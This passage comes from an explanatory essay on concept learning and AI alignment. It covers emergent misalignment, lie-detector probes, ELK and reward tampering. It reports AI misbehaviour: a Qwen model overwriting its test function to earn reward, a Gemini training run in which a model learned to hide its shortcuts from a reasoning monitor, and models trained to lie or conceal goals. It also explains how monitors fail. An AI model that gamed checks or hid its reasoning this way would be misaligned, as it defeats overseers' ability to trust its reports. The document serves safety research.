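Their alternative uses *regret*, the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's actual score. The agent tries to minimise its regret on the worst levels an adversary can find, rather than maximise its average score. A perfect agent would have no regret on any level. An agent within ε of perfect therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, including the rare ones, so its average regret on any mixture of those levels is also at most ε. A mouse that ignored the cheese would fail this standard if the adversary could find a single maze with the cheese elsewhere.

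In practice, the adversary is a program that stores 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and repeatedly trains it on them. ACCEL, a more advanced program, also makes altered copies of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on three maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed. The numbers of levels are estimates based on the length of the training runs and the batch size.

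| Task | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% | 160,000 |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% | 16,000 |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% | 310,000 |

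When distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the training set, or about 16,000 levels, ordinary training still produced a mouse that tended to run to the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded on that task at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at much lower shares. These methods selected distinguishing levels for the agent far more often than random sampling would have.

Each practical version of the regret-based methods also failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary can't store a level it has never come across. If there were none, the adversary needed a way to create them. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese when it altered a maze did well even when every original maze had the cheese in the corner.

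On the task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Calculating regret requires the best achievable score on a level, which the program normally estimates using the agent's best score there so far. When there are only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the program underestimates both the best achievable score and the regret, and gives the agent the wrong levels. When the researchers supplied the true best score for each level, ACCEL succeeded on all three tasks, even with a share of 0.001 per cent. They could do this because a computer can solve such small mazes exactly, which isn't possible for most real tasks.

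These numbers are a long way from the single wax orange that was enough for a learner certain of its labels. A network that maximises its average reward doesn't discard a rule because of one error, and a rare mistake barely lowers that average, so the share of distinguishing examples can matter more than their number. Longer training partly makes up for a low share. On the dish task, ordinary training with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels gradually stopped failing as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match most of the regret-based methods.

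The share of distinguishing examples needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the main experiments, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, ordinary training became fairly reliable even at low shares. So a teacher who doesn't know what the learner notices most easily can't work out in advance how many distinguishing examples to supply.

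All this assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that in practice, the designers of a reward may have forgotten to consider exactly those cases. If the teacher's scoring program counted a wax orange as an orange, an adversary that found one would only make matters worse.

### Insecure code and the assistant's character

A language model can replace the intended concept with one far broader than anything in the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them about code. In each, a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

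They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving the user malicious advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers to the selected questions.

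The most informative part of the study is a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' requests to say it was for a computer security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this made the broad misalignment largely disappear. So the insecure code alone can't have conveyed the broader concept. The new requests changed what kind of assistant would write the code, since a helpful assistant would give insecure code to a teacher who asks for it but wouldn't slip it into a stranger's program.

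At least three candidate concepts fit the original 6,000 examples:

- an assistant that writes insecure code and is otherwise normal
- an assistant that secretly harms its users
- an assistant with a generally malicious character

Narrow and broad misalignment differ only on topics the examples didn't include, so the model's choice between them had to come from its prior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) discusses work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, even though the narrow kind involves a smaller change in behaviour.

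*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the result depends on what the model had learned earlier. The researchers recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and could use it to predict how misaligned the models' later answers to particular questions would be. They also tried different training schedules, but none produced a solution that fitted the narrow examples equally well and did less damage elsewhere.

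The leading explanation is that the models have already learned something like a set of characters from human writing, and that the examples select one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. It identified a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying this feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. Wrong answers in many subjects besides code activated similar features.

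Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, then looked for the source of such features by searching a million web documents from a training collection for texts that matched them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. In stories about villains, a character who secretly sabotages someone's work is probably cruel in other ways. If so, the correlation that misled GPT-4o was in the text it had learned from years earlier, where the people who assembled the 6,000 examples couldn't see it. Human writing would then make "villain" a simple concept for a language model, as it does "orange".

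Experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a group of directions in the model's activity that represented bad characters before any harmful training. Removing those directions throughout the training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the harmful examples raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

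*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that these explanations rely on complicated interventions in a model's internal activity and on researchers' subjective descriptions of what the features mean. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead emphasizes the loss of earlier safety training. This view also has some support, since Vetter and colleagues found that the harmful training also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. But that loss alone would not easily explain why the control model, trained on the same insecure code, stayed mostly well behaved.

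The choice of examples also affects how far the misalignment spreads. In the Qwen experiments, a fixed number of bad examples produced more broad misalignment when they came from more subjects. People likewise generalised more broadly when they heard "fep" used for three different animals than when they heard it used for three Dalmatians. To convey the narrow concept, a teacher would need to include ordinary questions with good answers, which distinguish that concept from the malicious character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment afterwards, even if the data are unrelated to good or bad behaviour.

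## Lie detectors trained on labelled examples

Researchers also search a model's internal activity for signs of lying. Nobody can write down what a lie looks like inside a network, so researchers specify it with examples.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model used in many of these studies, each list has 8,192 numbers. A researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, or on honest and dishonest replies, and records the activations at one layer. A standard statistical method then finds a weight for each number that separates the two groups as well as possible. The score for a new case is

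*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₈₁₉₂*z*₈₁₉₂ + *b*,

where the *z*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. If the researcher labelled lies as positive, a score above zero means "lie". This is a *linear probe*. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a case lies.

The candidate concepts are all the possible directions, a hypothesis space with a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 8,193. A few hundred labelled statements will therefore usually leave many directions that fit all the labels.

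Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure Zech's team used for its pneumonia programs. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A result near 0 means the probe is inverted and ranks nearly every honest reply above nearly every lie. Reversing its scores would make it useful, but someone would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that it was inverted.

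### Recognising horses without seeing one

A probe can score well without having learned the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well such a probe can score, using an image-recognition network and concepts such as "horse". They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless pictures that this probe had misclassified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate those from other horseless pictures.

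The second probe was trained on pictures with no horses in them. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way still classified 74 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. Most of an ordinary probe's success could therefore come from things that appear alongside the concept, perhaps fields and fences for horses.

The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, the similarity was 0.44. Some similarity was inevitable, because the first probe had selected the second one's pictures.

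### An ally and a rival

Truth often coincides with the answer the model is supposed to give, and this overlap causes more trouble for lie detectors than any other. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the two with a game. The model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
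|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a probe for the secret value might fit it only on ally cases, where the model should be honest. In those cases the secret value and the prescribed answer always match, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. Probes for the two are fitted to the same labels, so they are the same probe. In rival cases the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the secret value is 0.1, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 0.9.

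Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, for playing this game until it lied to the rival every time. Probes fitted only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases at the model's final layer. Probes fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be found in the activations, and the low score didn't mean that the model had hidden or lost it.

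The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the two sets using equal numbers. But more ally cases would not have resolved the ambiguity, because the two labels match in all of them.

Probes fitted on ally cases don't always invert. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and for these models the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The labels were consistent with both readings, and which one the probe learned depended on something about each model's activations.

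Two probes for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, show how little a test on ally cases can reveal. Jayabahu told this model to deceive rivals, using 15 wordings of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Jayabahu fitted one probe under a reference wording and kept it fixed, and fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings. Under one of those 14, the fixed probe and the new probe both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080.

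A larger ally test might have revealed an odd mistake by one of the detectors, but it could not have shown which one followed the truth. The correct verdict on an ally case is the same whether the test is about the secret value or the prescribed answer, so only rival cases can show which of these a detector follows.

The game is an imperfect model of lying because the prompt states the secret value, so a probe may just detect a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe did no better than chance through layer 16 and scored 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests that it detected something the model had computed. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. Fitting on both kinds of case also requires labelled lies, which researchers may not have for a model not yet caught lying.

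### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Published lie detectors have similar problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 true and false replies from three models. The models gave the false replies while playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

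In the first test, every true reply came after the ordinary assistant's prompt and every false one came after a character's prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising only the prompt. In the second, the researchers put both replies after the character's prompt. In the third, the true reply broke an instruction that the false reply followed. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers built.

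| Training examples | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
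| Replies that repeat or contradict the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes' scores in the second test depended heavily on whether their training prompts gave away the label. The fourth and fifth probes learned from true and false replies to the same prompt, and their scores barely fell. The first three learned from examples whose prompts differed between honest and dishonest cases, and two of them fell below chance.

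Training the probes on identical prompts didn't help with obedience. All the earlier probes scored below chance on the third test, except one that had been inverted on the first. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect rule-breaking. Developers train models to be honest, so a false statement usually breaks a rule as well.

The researchers trained their new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The training set included both a correct and an incorrect answer to each of these questions, labelled according to the facts, so the answer that followed the instruction was always labelled false. The perfect score on the third test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training set to produce it. The score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training set included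 no flat-earthers or other characters.

Other proxies probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

### Whether deception is one concept

A probe could also fail because the things people call deception have too little in common. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They used probes like the first one in the table, trained on examples that pair an instruction to be honest or deceptive with the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". Because the statement is unfinished, the probe can't rely on whether it is true.

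Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception involve different intentions.

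They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Across ten test datasets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-purpose pair reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

Choosing a probe after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, so the probes were also compared on separate halves of each dataset. The probe that came first on one half also came first on the other 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On artificial datasets made for each kind of deception, the probe written for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only eight. Specialised probes seem to help, but the kind of deception is only a rough guide to which probe will detect it best.

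Some of the standard probe's errors look like the confusion in the ally game. In one case, a model prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because the role called for a lie.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a model has some directions that represent truth in general and others that represent only one kind. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

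So when a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a general direction that its training examples didn't single out. Ying and colleagues also found evidence for specific directions. After they removed the general directions from the activations, others still worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest.

The researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. In one of Ying's datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. When a prompt calls for false answers, von Klinski and colleagues count the false ones as lies. No probe could match both teams' labels for the same reply, so the teams would have to agree on what counts as a lie before anyone could build a universal lie detector.

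### Successes and repairs

Some probes do transfer for reasons beyond wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes trained on true and false statements about cities, some of them negated. On negated statements about Spanish translations, the probes were 96 per cent accurate in one Llama model and 99 per cent in another. A classifier that used only the wording was 50 per cent accurate.

A perfect score isn't always stronger evidence than a lower one. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 on all six transfers between lies about geography, science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

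The way researchers set a probe's threshold can also make its results look better than they are. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in how the released code set that threshold. With the discrepancy corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies in a role-play dataset. AUROC can't reveal this kind of problem because it depends only on how the probe's scores rank the replies, not on the threshold.

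Cooney and colleagues also compared lies that a model is prompted to tell with lies it has been trained to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's kind fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and a "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Using Natarajan's more varied instruction pairs didn't help on average, even on prompted lies, where the median fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

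Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much more success with models trained to conceal a goal, including seven from Cooney's team. To avoid philosophical uncertainty about what counts as deception, they looked only for statements the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources, and some of their probes combine activations from many layers and tokens.

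Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer was honest, "yes" is honest and "no" is a lie, and the reverse is true if the first answer was dishonest. Hollinsworth and colleagues included all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only a dishonest first answer or only the word "no".

In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it gave the same denial of having the goal. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe scored above 0.9 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers present evidence that this last model doesn't always believe it has the goal, so some of its denials may not be lies. A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and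 compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. On these eight models, it did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results on lies about knowledge. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, so a rule that flags every denial, true or false, scores 0.916 without using any activations.

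Al Zami and colleagues therefore also tested their directions only on replies that read "I do not know the answer." They had derived these directions from a model playing honest and deceptive characters. On two of the four models, the main directions did no better on these replies than random directions. They then built another direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Because the denials were scripted, their wording could not have served as a proxy for lying, but the questions could have, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95 per cent of the time.

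Another repair limits the hypothesis space instead of changing the examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split the training activations of a probe trained on role-play into 100 main directions of variation, and a language model judged which of these seemed likely to reflect deception in other settings too. Limiting the probe to the 19 best raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that conceal insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Choosing the directions with labelled examples from the new setting gave scores of 0.929 and 0.832. Directions that transfer were therefore available in both cases, but the original training hadn't isolated them.

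None of these repairs helps if the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset that counts a model as lying if it answers a hazardous question correctly under neutral wording and incorrectly under pressure. They had a language model check the answer marked as correct for each question, and it disagreed for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest replies. The checker may have been wrong about some of these, but a probe that fitted every label would probably have learned some of the dataset's mistakes.

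## When the learner models the labels instead of the objects

A learner that fits every label may learn a dataset's labeling mistakes one by one. A more capable learner could work out why the mistakes occur and adopt a concept that predicts them. That concept would fit the labels better than the concept the teacher meant.

Arbital's webcam lesson shows how this can happen when two people share the teacher's job. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the camera. The other, the labeller, watches the pedestal and presses a button when she sees a strawberry, which marks the case as a positive example.

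### From the farm to the button

Each press of the button comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, and the first person puts it on the pedestal. Light from it reaches the camera and the labeller's eyes. She comes to believe that it is a strawberry, and her finger presses the button. A candidate concept can be about any link in this chain:

- something that came from a strawberry farm
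- a strawberry
- something that looks like a strawberry on camera
- something the labeller believes is a strawberry
- anything that gets the button pressed

In an ordinary lesson, all five can fit every label. After training, the machine can supply its own objects, which may satisfy some of the five but not others. A good plastic strawberry satisfies the last three, while a small robot that runs over and presses the button satisfies only the last.

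Mistakes in the labels favour concepts about later links in the causal chain. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither facts about strawberries or farms nor her beliefs explain that label, because she never took the scarf for a strawberry. To predict such labels, a learner has to account for the banana peel on the floor. A concept about an earlier link leaves out anything that happens afterwards, such as the slip, while a concept about a later link can still reflect everything before it, since strawberries cause presses through the labeller's beliefs.

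The table shows 100 labelled cases with three errors. Two are plastic strawberries that fooled the labeller, and the third is the scarf.

| Objects | Cases | Label | Is a strawberry | Looks like one to the labeller | Gets the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberries | 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other things | 47 | no | no | no | no |
| Plastic strawberries | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
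| Scarf, during the slip | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Labels the concept gets wrong | | | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The intended concept comes last, although it is right about all 100 objects.

### When the intended concept stays ahead

The learner can consider a concept's complexity as well as its fit to the labels. If it assumes that 3 per cent of labels are wrong, each label that disagrees with a concept adds about 5 bits to that concept's total, and the lowest total wins. "Is a strawberry" disagrees with three labels, which adds 15 bits, while "looks like one to the labeller" disagrees with one, which adds 5. But the second concept also needs a description of the labeller, including what she can see from her chair and which fakes fool her. If that takes an extra 200 bits, the intended concept still has the lower total, by 190 bits.

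The lead shrinks as she labels more objects. If 2 in every 100 are still plastic strawberries that fool her, the concept about her beliefs gains 10 bits per 100 objects and catches up after 2,000. Beyond that, more data of the same quality increasingly favors the concept about her beliefs.

Random labelling errors are less of a problem than errors with a pattern, like always accepting good plastic fruit. No concept can predict errors that are unrelated to anything the learner can observe, so a tolerance for noise is enough to handle them, however many examples there are. The teachers could remove the plastic-fruit pattern by cutting open every object before labelling it. "Is a strawberry" and "passes this labeller's inspection" would then fit the labels equally well, and the learner would still prefer the shorter concept. The two concepts would still disagree about a fake good enough to pass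 the inspection, but the training set would contain no such fake.

As with "smile", the number of extra bits depends on what the learner already knows. A system that knows a lot about human eyesight and habits might need only 20 more bits to refer to what this person would believe, and the lead would then disappear after 200 cases. Arbital warns that this could happen after deployment, when a machine that understood only strawberries during development comes to understand the labeller's psychology.

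### Why experiments favour the button

A distinguishing example, such as a plastic strawberry labelled "no", can rule out a proxy only if the person giving the label can tell the difference.

Suppose the machine can't tell whether the concept is "strawberry" or "something the labeller believes is a strawberry". It makes a convincing plastic strawberry and puts it on the pedestal. The labeller presses the button, which is evidence against "strawberry", the intended concept. The machine could then test whether her belief matters by pressing the button itself while the pedestal is empty. This also produces a positive label, which favours "anything that gets the button pressed". Both experiments are valid tests of what causes the labels, but the teachers wanted the labels to provide information about strawberries, and the experiments interfere with that.

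A third person with an override button would catch the first fake. But that person's verdict would then become the label, and a capable machine could learn to predict or bypass it too.

*Steering RL Training*, which tests ways to stop models from gaming their rewards, reports similar behaviour in a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers rewarded the model for solving programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run they observed, and did it 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation environment. The researchers left this loophole open on purpose, so the result is little evidence of how often such loopholes occur. It shows that a learner can reach the last link in the chain without deep knowledge of people when that link is easy to reach. Larger models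 also reason about how others will check their work, and OpenAI has published an example in which a model speculates about hidden tests.

### A penalty on written reasoning

The same ambiguity arises when a label marks something as bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as special-casing the tests. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and separate from any production model.

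During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop was therefore mostly a change in how often the model mentioned its shortcuts.

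Google meant to discourage shortcuts, but it penalised text that described them. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. It could learn the second way without understanding the penalty, because training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids a penalty. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

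### An image and its cause

Even if the labeller makes no mistakes, the machine receives only the pixels that the strawberry caused. If it defines its concept in terms of those pixels, it could satisfy its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its own camera.

A program that only sorts photographs can accept a picture of a strawberry as a strawberry, and nobody minds. But this problem matters for almost any goal about the outside world, because people rarely want a machine merely to receive a certain image. Yudkowsky proposes studying a small-scale version of it. Researchers would build a learner that has a causal model of its surroundings and can form concepts about any part of it, including its own camera images. They would also give it the means to fool its camera or make fakes. They would succeed if it learned a goal about the object and kept pursuing the object even when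 it could fake the image.

Arbital adds a simulated labeller to the test. The labeller should make regular mistakes, and the learner should be able to press the button directly. Some of the mistakes and some of the chances to press the button should appear only after training, to imitate a machine that gains new abilities. A learner that behaves well only because it has never had a chance to cheat would then fail the test.

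### Reporting what happened or what a person would conclude

A machine that predicts the world well may contain the information that a strawberry is fake when the people watching don't know it. They could ask the machine if they knew how to train it to answer honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI-safety research organisation, calls this training problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out in 2021.

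LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the basic case. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's prediction depends on the tampering, so information about it is somewhere inside the model, but the predicted video doesn't show the tampering.

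Engineers could add a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about it. They would train the reporter on questions that people had already answered. *Prizes for ELK proposals* compares two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the model has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what the camera shows and then answers as a person who saw only that would. The table shows their answers to the question "Is there a strawberry on the pedestal?"

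| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strawberry stays | Strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Someone takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | Strawberry | no | yes | yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two, the reporters are indistinguishable. If it includes a case like the third, the label favours the human simulator, as the plastic strawberries did. The lie detectors fitted only to allies had a similar ambiguity, but the researchers knew the secret value and could label the rival cases. In ELK's hardest cases, the right answer is represented only in the model, so people can't supply the correct label.

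Penalising complexity may not help here. A direct translator has to translate the model's representation of the world, which might be vast and strange, into human ideas, while a human simulator needs only a model of how people interpret what they see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* therefore considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. In those cases, a simplicity prior favours the wrong reporter even if every label is correct.

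A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same thing, while a direct translator's answers also depend on what happened off camera. Some entrants in ARC's prize contest therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick any story consistent with the video and answer as if it were true. Its answers would vary as much as required without giving any information about what happened. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but the problem is still open.

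### Pointing at a common cause

The Alignment Research Center's later approach bypasses the labels and looks for whatever makes certain observations occur together. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains this with a simulated grid whose cells turn on and off according to fixed rules. Two sensors on the grid each fire on 0.1 per cent of steps. If they were independent, the first would fire and the second would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This actually happens on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often, because a *glider*, a pattern of five "on" cells that moves across the grid, sets off one sensor and then the other.

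The explanation for the correlation would be that a glider sometimes appears and nothing gets in its way. To judge a new case, a program checks whether both are true. If the sensors fired for some other reason, the program flags the case, even if the readings look normal.

Strawberries have a similar set of correlated properties, including their shape, red colour, seeds and flavour. A machine could count something as a strawberry only if its observations of these properties all came from their usual common cause. A plastic fruit or a picture in front of the camera would not count, however convincing it looked.

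The program needs a rule for ignoring rare causes. ARC suggests accepting any explanation that accounts for, say, 99.9 per cent of the correlation in training, and flagging a new case if at least one such explanation fails to cover it. This works only if fakes are very rare in training. In the lesson with 100 cases, only 50 of the 52 objects that look like strawberries (96 per cent) are real. If the program went by appearance alone, any explanation that reached 99.9 per cent would have to include the plastic ones, so the program wouldn't flag them.

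The rule can also reject too much. An explanation of strawberries can be split into one part for those that arrive before a certain date and another for those that arrive later. If the date falls after training ends, the first part alone explains every training case, and the program would flag every strawberry that arrives after that date. This is the "grue" problem again. ARC hopes to exclude these split explanations because the original one never used the date. Strawberries that arrive by an unusual route are harder to handle, since the explanation may include the usual route. ARC's idea is to point at the latest cause the observations share, which would be the berry and not the supermarket, but it was unsure whether this would work.

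### Where the research stands

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a more basic problem. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes methods for estimating how often a network will behave in a certain way from its structure, without relying on a sample of its outputs. It assumes a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and mostly sets aside the risk that a smarter model could fool that detector, which is a larger-scale version of the plastic strawberry problem.

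In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, reported that nobody had turned the idea of detecting good results that occur for the wrong reasons into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work was mostly set aside for the time being. The researcher calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem", and doesn't expect to be able to test solutions for years.

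ARC's executive director is more hopeful in *Returning to ARC*, but gives the organisation only about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The plan depends on explaining what networks do, with not much more effort than training them takes, and the director thinks this is less than 50 per cent likely to succeed. Such explanations might let engineers define a goal by what causes people's observations, though ARC has spent little time on this recently.

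Progress is also hard to measure. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and contrasted these with problems such as jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.

### Other proposed answers

Arbital suggests letting the machine model the whole chain but limiting what its goal can refer to. The machine would use the labeller's psychology to explain her mistakes, but would form the concept "strawberry" by looking for a simple, direct relation between the object and the label. Predicting the labels well would then be separate from having a good goal. The scarf would count as evidence about banana peel and would not change the concept "strawberry".

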